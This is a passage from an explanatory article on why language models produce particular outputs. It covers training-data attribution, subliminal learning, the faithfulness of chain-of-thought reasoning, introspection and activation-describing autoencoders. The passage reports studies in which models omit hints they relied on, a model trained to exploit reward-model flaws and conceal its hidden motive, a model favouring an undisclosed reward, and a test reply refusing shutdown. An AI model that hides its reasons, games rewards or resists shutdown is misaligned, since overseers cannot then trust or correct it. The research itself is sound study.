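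The gradient of the example's loss is a list with one number per weight. Each number is the rate at which the model's error on that example would rise if that weight increased. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights to reduce the error.

The Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data by measuring how sharply the total error curves as the weights change. The more sharply the error curves, the less one more example can move a weight, because moving it would raise the error on the other examples. Multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian adjusts for this and gives an estimate of how far each weight would move. The gradient of the output's score then converts those movements into a change in the score of, say, "thief".

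Take an invented model with two weights that do not affect each other, so that multiplying by the inverse Hessian just means dividing by each weight's curvature:

| Weight | Gradient of the score | Gradient of the example's loss | Curvature | Contribution to influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.5 | 10 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

The influence is 0.4. To predict the effect of one extra copy of the example, the researcher divides this by the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, the score would rise by 0.0004, and removing the example would lower it by the same amount. Weight A matters a third as much as weight B, but without the curvature it would seem to matter more than three times as much.

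In a real model the weights affect each other, so the Hessian has an entry for every pair, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for 52 billion weights. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds each layer's table from two much smaller ones.

The formula also assumes that training found the single best set of weights, but large networks have many equally good sets, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues explain that, in practice, the estimate describes how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it slightly to fit one example better while keeping its weights and outputs close to their current values. They accept that this poorly matches retraining from scratch, and they expect the estimate to miss cases in which an example helped a complex mechanism to form.

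### What influenced small and large models

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. One test used a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and wrote that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with that reply but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One described Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing under their own authority", and another was about a coalition government that had no right to "continue existing".

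For the largest model, the most influential passages shared few words with the reply but had a similar theme. The top one was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. For other outputs too, the larger models drew on texts that resembled the output in meaning, sometimes in a different language. But a passage had a noticeable influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion.

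The influence was concentrated, but in more than a handful of passages. In a 22-billion-weight model, the top 1 per cent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the positive influence, depending on the output. Even these passages had little influence individually. An influence of 1 would make a completion 2.7 times as likely, but in the eight cases that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, no passage's influence reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. They concluded that the outputs came from the combined effect of many examples. No single document explains outputs like these, and a full explanation would be a list far too long to read.

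These results are early and incomplete. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining text and did not cover fine-tuning, although the replies came from a larger, fine-tuned model. They also checked their estimates against the nudged model described above, because retraining would have taken too much compute. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported consistently poor results on most of the tasks they tried. They blamed the approximations, incomplete training and the definition of influence itself, because a change in the weights does not reliably go with a change in behaviour.

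### Tests with a known answer

One way to check an attribution method is to teach a model something it could have learned from nowhere else. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. They then asked about each fact in a new format and counted how many of the responsible documents each method ranked at the top.

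The methods did much worse when several documents taught the same fact. The method introduced in *TRAK* (2023) found about 90 per cent of the responsible documents when each fact had one document, and under 10 per cent when each had 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Most other gradient-based methods did badly throughout. A simple search for shared words did better than any of them, partly because the invented names were distinctive.

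Yu and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the usual measure of error. Once a model has learned a fact and gives the correct next token a probability of 99 per cent, training pushes up that token's score with a strength of only 0.01, compared with 0.77 in the earlier example of "thief". The words that taught the fact therefore contribute almost nothing to the document's gradient, and the other words outweigh them. Yu and colleagues switched to a measure whose gradient does not shrink in this way and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of responsible documents that one simple method found from 1 per cent to 100.

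They also used retraining to check the new measure on an existing benchmark of facts and the texts that state them. The measure improved the results of all three methods they tested, by up to 4.9 times. But the check involved fine-tuning on a small set of documents, a much easier setting than pretraining on trillions of tokens.

Evidence about pretraining itself comes from smaller models. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who used influence functions to find the training text behind a model's toxic language. The model had 160 million weights and was trained on a billion tokens. Dropping the 10 per cent of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Dropping half of all the documents reduced it by a third, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

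The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues instead penalised small clusters of high-scoring tokens during pretraining, about 2 per cent of all tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten in models of up to a billion weights. This is good evidence that attribution can find training data that affect a model's behaviour. But Matlin and colleagues caution that the success of such a change does not prove that the explanation behind it was right.

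### Matching outputs to training text

OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for word-for-word matches between a model's answer and the 4.6 trillion tokens of text that trained the model. Its index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

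For each point in a model's answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest string of words starting there that also appears in the training data. It discards strings that run across sentences and keeps the rarest of the rest, about 23 for an average answer. Then it retrieves up to ten documents for each string and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace found the same words in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

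Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as a cause. A match with the fan fiction does not show that the model got the line there. The same phrase may appear in many other documents, and the model might have written it without having seen any particular one of them. Only removing the fan fiction from the training data and retraining the model would show whether the fan fiction made a difference.

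A document can also influence an answer without matching it. Matlin and colleagues cite work on tracing facts in which some of the most influential texts never stated the fact, but contained information about the person or place involved, or about facts of that type. A word-for-word search can miss even a direct source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it often failed to rank the true source first, because each new name broke the match.

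Liu and colleagues say that any provider with full access to a model's training data could offer a tool like OLMoTrace. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company has that access. Outsiders can search the public web for a phrase, but they cannot tell whether a page they find was in the training data, how many copies there were, or what data the company used for fine-tuning. They also cannot remove a document and retrain the model. Releasing only the weights does not solve this, because an influence function also needs the text of each training example. With the weights alone, users can study the model's computation, but they have to rely on the developer's account of where its behavior came from.

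### A liking for owls, learned from numbers

Access to the training data may not be enough to explain a model's outputs. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from text that has no visible connection with it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls. They then give it a few numbers, such as 192, 437 and 362, and ask it to continue the sequence. It replies with 654, 823, 571 and so on. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on thousands of these sequences. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl, though its training examples contained neither owls nor the teacher's instruction.

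The size of the effect varies widely. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. The student named the cat 3 per cent of the time when they let every weight change, and 87 per cent of the time when they kept the original weights fixed and trained only the smallest possible adapter, a small add-on to the model. The effect also occurs with data other than numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tried eight new kinds of task and found that animal preferences passed to the student in all of them.

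Cloud and colleagues reported that the effect requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs moves it in a similar direction, whatever the outputs are about. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on the small open Pythia models, only some of which share starting weights. They counted a preference for an animal as passed on only if the student gave that animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did.

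| What teacher and student shared (Pythia) | Runs in which the preference passed on | Typical rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing a base model therefore makes the effect far stronger but isn't necessary. In a second family of models, the effect was again strongest when the two models were the same, but sharing only the starting weights gave no clear advantage. Where starting weights matter, the training examples only partly explain the output, since the same number sequences can produce a strong preference for an animal in one model and almost none in another.

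### Why the numbers carry a preference

Researchers have not settled how training on a list of numbers can give a model a preference for owls. Zur and colleagues propose that some animal and number tokens are entangled. A model's vocabulary has far more tokens than its final vector has dimensions, so some unrelated tokens end up with similar directions, much as features do under superposition. Making "owl" more likely might then also make "087" slightly more likely, and training a student model to write "087" would make "owl" more likely.

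An experiment in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) supports this for a preferred digit. The preference passed to the student when the digit's direction overlapped with those of related tokens, and not at all when the researchers removed the overlap. But *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that two tokens can have similar directions, or tend to become likely together, without one controlling the other. Schrodi and colleagues also found that preferences could pass to the student without this kind of entanglement. They traced most of the effect to a few positions where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers.

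Much of the link between a teacher model's love of cats and the numbers it writes seems to be an accident of the model's weights, which the student can pick up because its weights have the same accidents. If the link had a meaning that people could discover, such as the teacher writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, random noise in the weights should blur that meaning and weaken the effect on the student. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added such noise to a model and used the result as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

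The frequency of each number may carry part of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that kept only how often each one occurred. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in the other family. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, similar changes had removed most of the effect. The mechanism may well differ between models.

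Some researchers doubt that the effect matters much. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it depends on LoRA, a common type of adapter. Their evidence was that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights and was strongest with medium-sized adapters. They also found that changing the prompt could greatly weaken it. One student named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 per cent when the prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training, but in 12.9 per cent with no introduction.

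The claim about adapters has not held up. Feng and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with the smallest adapters once they tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) separately for each size. The effect also appeared without adapters, given much more data, and Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia by training all the weights. Feng and colleagues suspect that any limit on how a model can change favours simple changes, and that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than thousands of separate adjustments. The dependence on matching prompts is a more serious limitation, though it means that a tester who used a different prompt could miss the preference.

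A person reading the number sequences would find nothing about owls. Influence functions might still find the cause, since they do not depend on what a text means. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* They ranked the training data with several methods and trained new students on different parts of the ranking. One method, EK-FAC, worked well in one model when the teacher preferred dogs. Training on the top-ranked tenth of the tokens produced as strong a preference as training on the full set. For elephants in the same model, EK-FAC separated the data much less clearly. In a version of Olmo 3, ranking whole sequences made almost no difference for any animal except the dog. The researchers could not explain why the method worked in some cases and failed in others.

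The positions that Schrodi and colleagues had identified were the most reliable guide overall, but finding them requires other teachers with different favourite animals, and an investigator who does not know what preference to look for may not have such teachers. Hadley and Gultepe add that tracing the behaviour to the right data would still leave the connection between them unclear. An investigator could prove by retraining that a few hundred numbers caused the liking for owls without being able to say what those numbers have to do with owls.

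## The view that the model can put its reasons into words

If a person asks a language model why it chose an odd metaphor, it will answer in fluent sentences, which are much easier to read than an attribution graph or a list of influential documents. Some researchers hope to find the reason for an output in such explanations. They study the reasoning a model writes before its answer, its replies to questions about itself, and descriptions of its activations that a second model has learned to write.

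An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the output. A false explanation with no sign that it is false is a confabulation. The two can read the same, so researchers test explanations on cases where they already know the true cause or can change it themselves.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. There is a good mechanical argument for taking this text seriously. A model has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it later, as a person does when doing a sum on paper. When it does this, the text is part of the process that produces the answer.

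A model's written reasoning may leave out something that affected its answer, because the model can still draw on any part of the prompt through attention. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing the usual test for this. In 2023 they biased prompts towards a particular answer, for example by adding a remark that an expert had suggested it. The models' answers shifted towards that answer, but their written reasoning did not mention the influence.

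In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that write long chains of thought. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint, then answers it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If it switches to that option, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether the reasoning acknowledges this:

> faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

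Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

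Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions and blunter hints, each pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to the size of the model. A second method searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models:

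| What the hint told the model | Rate with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Rate with keywords and three other judges |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt mark this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

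The results of the two methods differ most for the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The keyword search counts any mention, while Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model might mention the professor's opinion, appear to set it aside and then argue for the professor's answer on other grounds. The keyword search would count that as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for dependence might not.

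DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice its rate in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, because each model answered each question without a hint only once, and a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The rates therefore depend heavily on the test, but both studies found many switched answers whose reasoning gave no sign of the hint.

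People who see only the final answer learn even less. A rougher keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, without artificial planted hints. One sign is that a model justifies contradictory answers. For example, it might give plausible reasons for answering "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter.

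### When the reasoning is decoration

A chain of thought can also describe deliberation that makes no difference to the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. At each stage of the reasoning, they tried to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. One method was to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Another was to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. For comparison, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and name the option, if any, that the reasoning had reached.

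On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while Gemini could not identify the answer from the text until later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. They measured it as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A difference near zero means the two rose together, as they should if the model is working out the answer in the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so some of the mismatch remained even on hard questions.

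One of the easier questions was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability of more than 90 per cent before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction didn't change. Another question was about what a line of code would print in Python 3. At first the probe predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, an older version of the language. At step 38, the text mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to a new answer.

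Written changes of mind were about twice as common per step when the probe's confidence was not consistently high, which suggests that they often reflect real uncertainty. But they did not reliably occur just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction, so the text is a poor guide to when the model's answer changed.

Boppana and colleagues also tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent. On MMLU-Redux, this cut the number of tokens by 68 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. The small loss suggests that some of the text that seemed unnecessary was still correcting mistakes. All of these questions were multiple-choice, so it is unclear whether the reasoning a model writes before a poem is more like its reasoning when recalling a term or when solving a hard physics problem.

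### Asking the model how it did something

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 showed Claude 3.5 Haiku estimating the rough total by one route and finding its last digit by another. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. That method is correct, but it differs from the procedure shown in the graph.

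A likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. It could learn to explain addition by imitating the many descriptions of carrying the one in its training text. To predict the right sum, it had to develop a method that works within its layers, which no training text describes. Other models also seem to add in ways that schoolbooks don't teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a three-dimensional spiral. They propose that the models add by combining positions on the helix, much as one adds hours on a clock face.

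People also give false accounts of their own behaviour, as Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites that work and a more encouraging experiment on models, in which Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to different factors in a decision. The models then reported those weights accurately, although they could not have inferred them from the prompt. Plunkett and colleagues cautioned that the models might be recalling information about themselves stored during training, rather than observing the decision as they made it.

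### Detecting an injected thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model can report on its current activations. Under Lindsey's definition, the report must be accurate and must change if the internal state changes. The model must not simply infer the state from words it has already written. It must also represent something about the state, such as that it is unusual, before reporting it. Lindsey had only indirect evidence for this last condition.

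Lindsey first recorded the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for the concept. He added this pattern to the residual stream while the model answered a prompt which explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one.

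The injected patterns did not simply make the model more likely to write "yes", because they had no such effect on unrelated questions that it normally answered with "no". However, the model failed in most trials. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it said it did not detect a thought, then added that the ocean was calm.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can explain why it chose a word. Lindsey inserted "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model replied that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. Its explanation therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on whether the word suited the conversation. The result also shows that an intervention can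 lead a model to claim a word that someone else inserted.

Researchers have since reproduced injection detection in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how it works in Google's Gemma 3 27B. One group of features normally pushes the model to answer that it detects nothing. An injected concept activates other features in earlier layers, which suppress this group and make the model more likely to report an injection. The model names the concept through a largely separate mechanism in later layers, so it can detect an injection without identifying the concept.

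The ability to detect injected thoughts appears to come from fine-tuning. The pretrained version of Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one. In a version of Olmo 3, the model could tell the difference only after preference tuning. Training may also suppress the ability. When the researchers removed a pattern associated with refusals from the fine-tuned Gemma, detection of weak injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. False alarms also became more common with some changes to the prompt, such as asking only whether the model noticed anything unusual.

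A model's written replies may understate what it can detect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected one of nine concepts into Qwen-32B, another open model, and looked for weaker signals in the model's scores. It reports that the scores carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept was injected. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts without error would take 3.17 bits.

Singh and colleagues doubt that any of this amounts to introspection. In Lindsey's trials, the model's internal state was unusual exactly when there was an injection, so a model that detected only that something was unusual would have done just as well. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the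 test on the Claude model that Lindsey had used.

Singh and colleagues also reexamined a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned from examples to predict labels based on their own activations. A simple classifier that used only the input did at least as well, so the models could have succeeded without access to their later activations. When Singh and colleagues used arbitrary labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

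The low success rate may matter more than the definition of introspection to someone who wants to know why a model wrote "thief". About four times in five, Claude Opus 4.1 failed to report a single concept that Lindsey had strengthened, even though the prompt told it what to look for. A metaphor normally depends on many patterns at once, and nothing alerts the model to any of them.

### Translating activations into sentences

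Training might help a model that describes its own activations badly, but nobody knows the correct descriptions to train it on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a description by whether another model can use it to rebuild the activation. A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations, but from a list of feature strengths instead of ordinary sentences.

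The method starts with three copies of a model. One stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, takes a single activation vector and writes a description of less than 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor, reads only that description and produces a vector. Training tries to make the rebuilt vector match the original:

> loss = average of (distance between the original and the rebuilt vector)²

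The reconstructor learns from the error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues express the result as the share of variance explained:

> variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ average of (distance between the original vector and the mean vector)²

A reconstructor that always produced the mean vector would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance from the mean were 0.50 and the loss were 0.15, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions capture much of the activation but leave out a substantial part.

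The loss doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a code that people can't read. Some early versions produced garbled text while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned both copies on plain-English summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a model might be processing at the end of a passage. After the full training, they paraphrased the verbalizer's descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor was using the ordinary meaning of the text.

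### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6 with the couplet about a carrot, in which an older Claude model had planned its rhyme in advance. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. To test this, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and the researchers added the scaled difference to the model's activation. The line about a starving rabbit became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

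The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were incoherent, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried replacing the activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where earlier work had located the planned rhyme.

Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit might only have made the model more likely to write that word. A further experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd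 numbers more often, and the edit had a larger effect than a random change to the activation. The new word did not name an odd number, so the edit seems to have changed what the model represented about the reward. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear in Anthropic's public version of the model.

### What the descriptions get wrong

One description of the rabbit couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", although the prompt contained nothing like it. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses this example to warn that the descriptions can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions' claims against the original text. They found that a substantial share were false, and that this share stayed roughly the same throughout training even as the reconstructions improved.

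The descriptions were more reliable about the general subject than about names, quotations and other details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but cited a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results varied too much for this to be a reliable test of any single claim.

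These checks cover only claims about the text the model has read. If a description attributes a plan or a suspicion to the model, researchers have no text to compare it with. The verbalizer is itself a language model, and it may add a plausible inference that was not in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend confirming important claims by other methods.

They did this in a case where Opus 4.6 ignored its calculator's result. The correct answer was 491, but testers had rigged the calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem and influenced the answer more than the calculator's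 492 did.

Researchers also tested the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers in reinforcement learning, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to its training text, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. AI agents then investigated the model without access to its training data. Those that could read the descriptions found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for those that could not.

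### Why Claude answered English prompts in Russian

The method succeeded more clearly with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in another language, such as Russian, Arabic or Spanish, to prompts written entirely in English. One prompt that received a Russian reply mentioned vodka, which might seem to explain the language of the reply.

But the descriptions already referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka". A model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so the word could not have caused those references. The descriptions suggested instead that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

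They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The language of the reply appeared well before the reply began and kept recurring, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed close to zero. This made it unlikely that the verbalizer was naming foreign languages at random.

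The model seemed to be inferring the user's first language from very slight cues, or from none that a reader could see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that faulty fine-tuning data had taught it this. Someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn that some English prompts should get a Russian response. To predict which ones, it would have to detect traces of Russian in the English.

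The researchers later found training examples that matched this description. Anthropic states that these examples caused the switching. The evidence is strong but indirect, because it rests on finding the kind of data the hypothesis predicted. Retraining the model without those examples would be a direct test.

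## The view that complete explanations are out of reach

Anthropic's researchers traced the Russian replies to faulty training examples without knowing how Claude Opus 4.6 does most of what it does. Two groups of critics doubt that anyone should expect a complete explanation. Sceptics argue that the nature of neural networks probably rules out an explanation that is both complete and short enough for a person to grasp. Pragmatists leave that question open, but think complete explanation is too distant to be the field's main goal and that researchers can do useful work without it.

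### The argument from compression

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an article in the online publication AI Frontiers, argues that a leading model is too large to be captured in an explanation a person can use. The model's weights fill a file measured in terabytes, while a person can work with about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If so short a text captured what the model does, developers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. The article quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who similarly said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians, the problem would have been solved long ago.

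A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible one-kilobyte texts. There are 2 to the power of 8 trillion possible one-terabyte files, so almost none of them can have its own exact one-kilobyte description. Trained models could be among the exceptions because, unlike random files, they are trained on text full of regularities, and many different sets of weights behave identically.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a summary loses the unusual cases. Suppose someone summarises a model by saying that it writes "thief" when the text has mentioned a crime. That might be right for most prompts but wrong for a poem in which the model writes "thief" to rhyme with "grief". They argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule gets right, and these are often the cases in which failures are dangerous.

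They compare a model's choices to a driver's choice between two parking spaces. Sometimes there is an obvious reason, such as shade from a tree, but often many small influences add up and the driver can't name them. A model's choice of "thief" might likewise depend a little on each of thousands of features.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look for explanations, but in patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists predict the weather without following each molecule. They favour representation engineering, an approach that Hendrycks helped to develop. In support, they note that removing an entire layer often changes a model's behaviour very little. This shows some redundancy, but removing one layer of 36 shrinks a model by only about 3 per cent, whereas a one-kilobyte explanation of a one-terabyte model would be a billion times smaller than the model.

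### Would a fully explained model be an expert system?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, offers a proof by contradiction. It turns on expert systems, the leading approach to AI in the 1980s, in which engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as "if ... then" rules. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
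2. A full explanation would be a set of readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the first step.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly those that rules can't capture. He illustrates this with Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*. Ding's best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the thickness of the blade, the gap between the bones and much else, and each of these affects the best choice of the others. He can't put his skill fully into words, so an apprentice has to learn it by practice.

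The weak point in Cheng's argument is the move from the third step to the fourth. The rules engineers got from specialists were not enough, but a far longer set recovered from a trained network might be. A model's weights and formulas are a set of explicit rules, and a computer that follows them does everything the model does. These rules contain billions of numbers and aren't readable, but to exclude them the argument needs some limit on length or complexity. With that limit, it becomes a version of the compression argument.

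The conclusion is also stronger than the steps support. Even if no set of rules covers everything a model does, some of its valuable capabilities could have readable explanations. For example, Lindsey and colleagues explained part of how Claude plans a rhyme, although no programmer gave it rules for doing so.

The argument also does not rule out explaining a single output. Cheng defines a full explanation as one that covers every input, so a single failure defeats it. Explaining why a model wrote "thief" in reply to one prompt is a much smaller task, and Cheng accepts that local, approximate explanations have scientific and safety value. He also cites a 2025 theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs, but such an explanation can still be right about the input in question.

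Cheng doubts that another AI system could supply the missing explanations. He argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorem would limit a model's ability to explain itself, and that a larger model would itself need explaining. Under the theorem, a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove every true arithmetic statement, but a model could still correctly describe one of its own activations. People can also test a larger model's claims by experiment without knowing how the model produced them.

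### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

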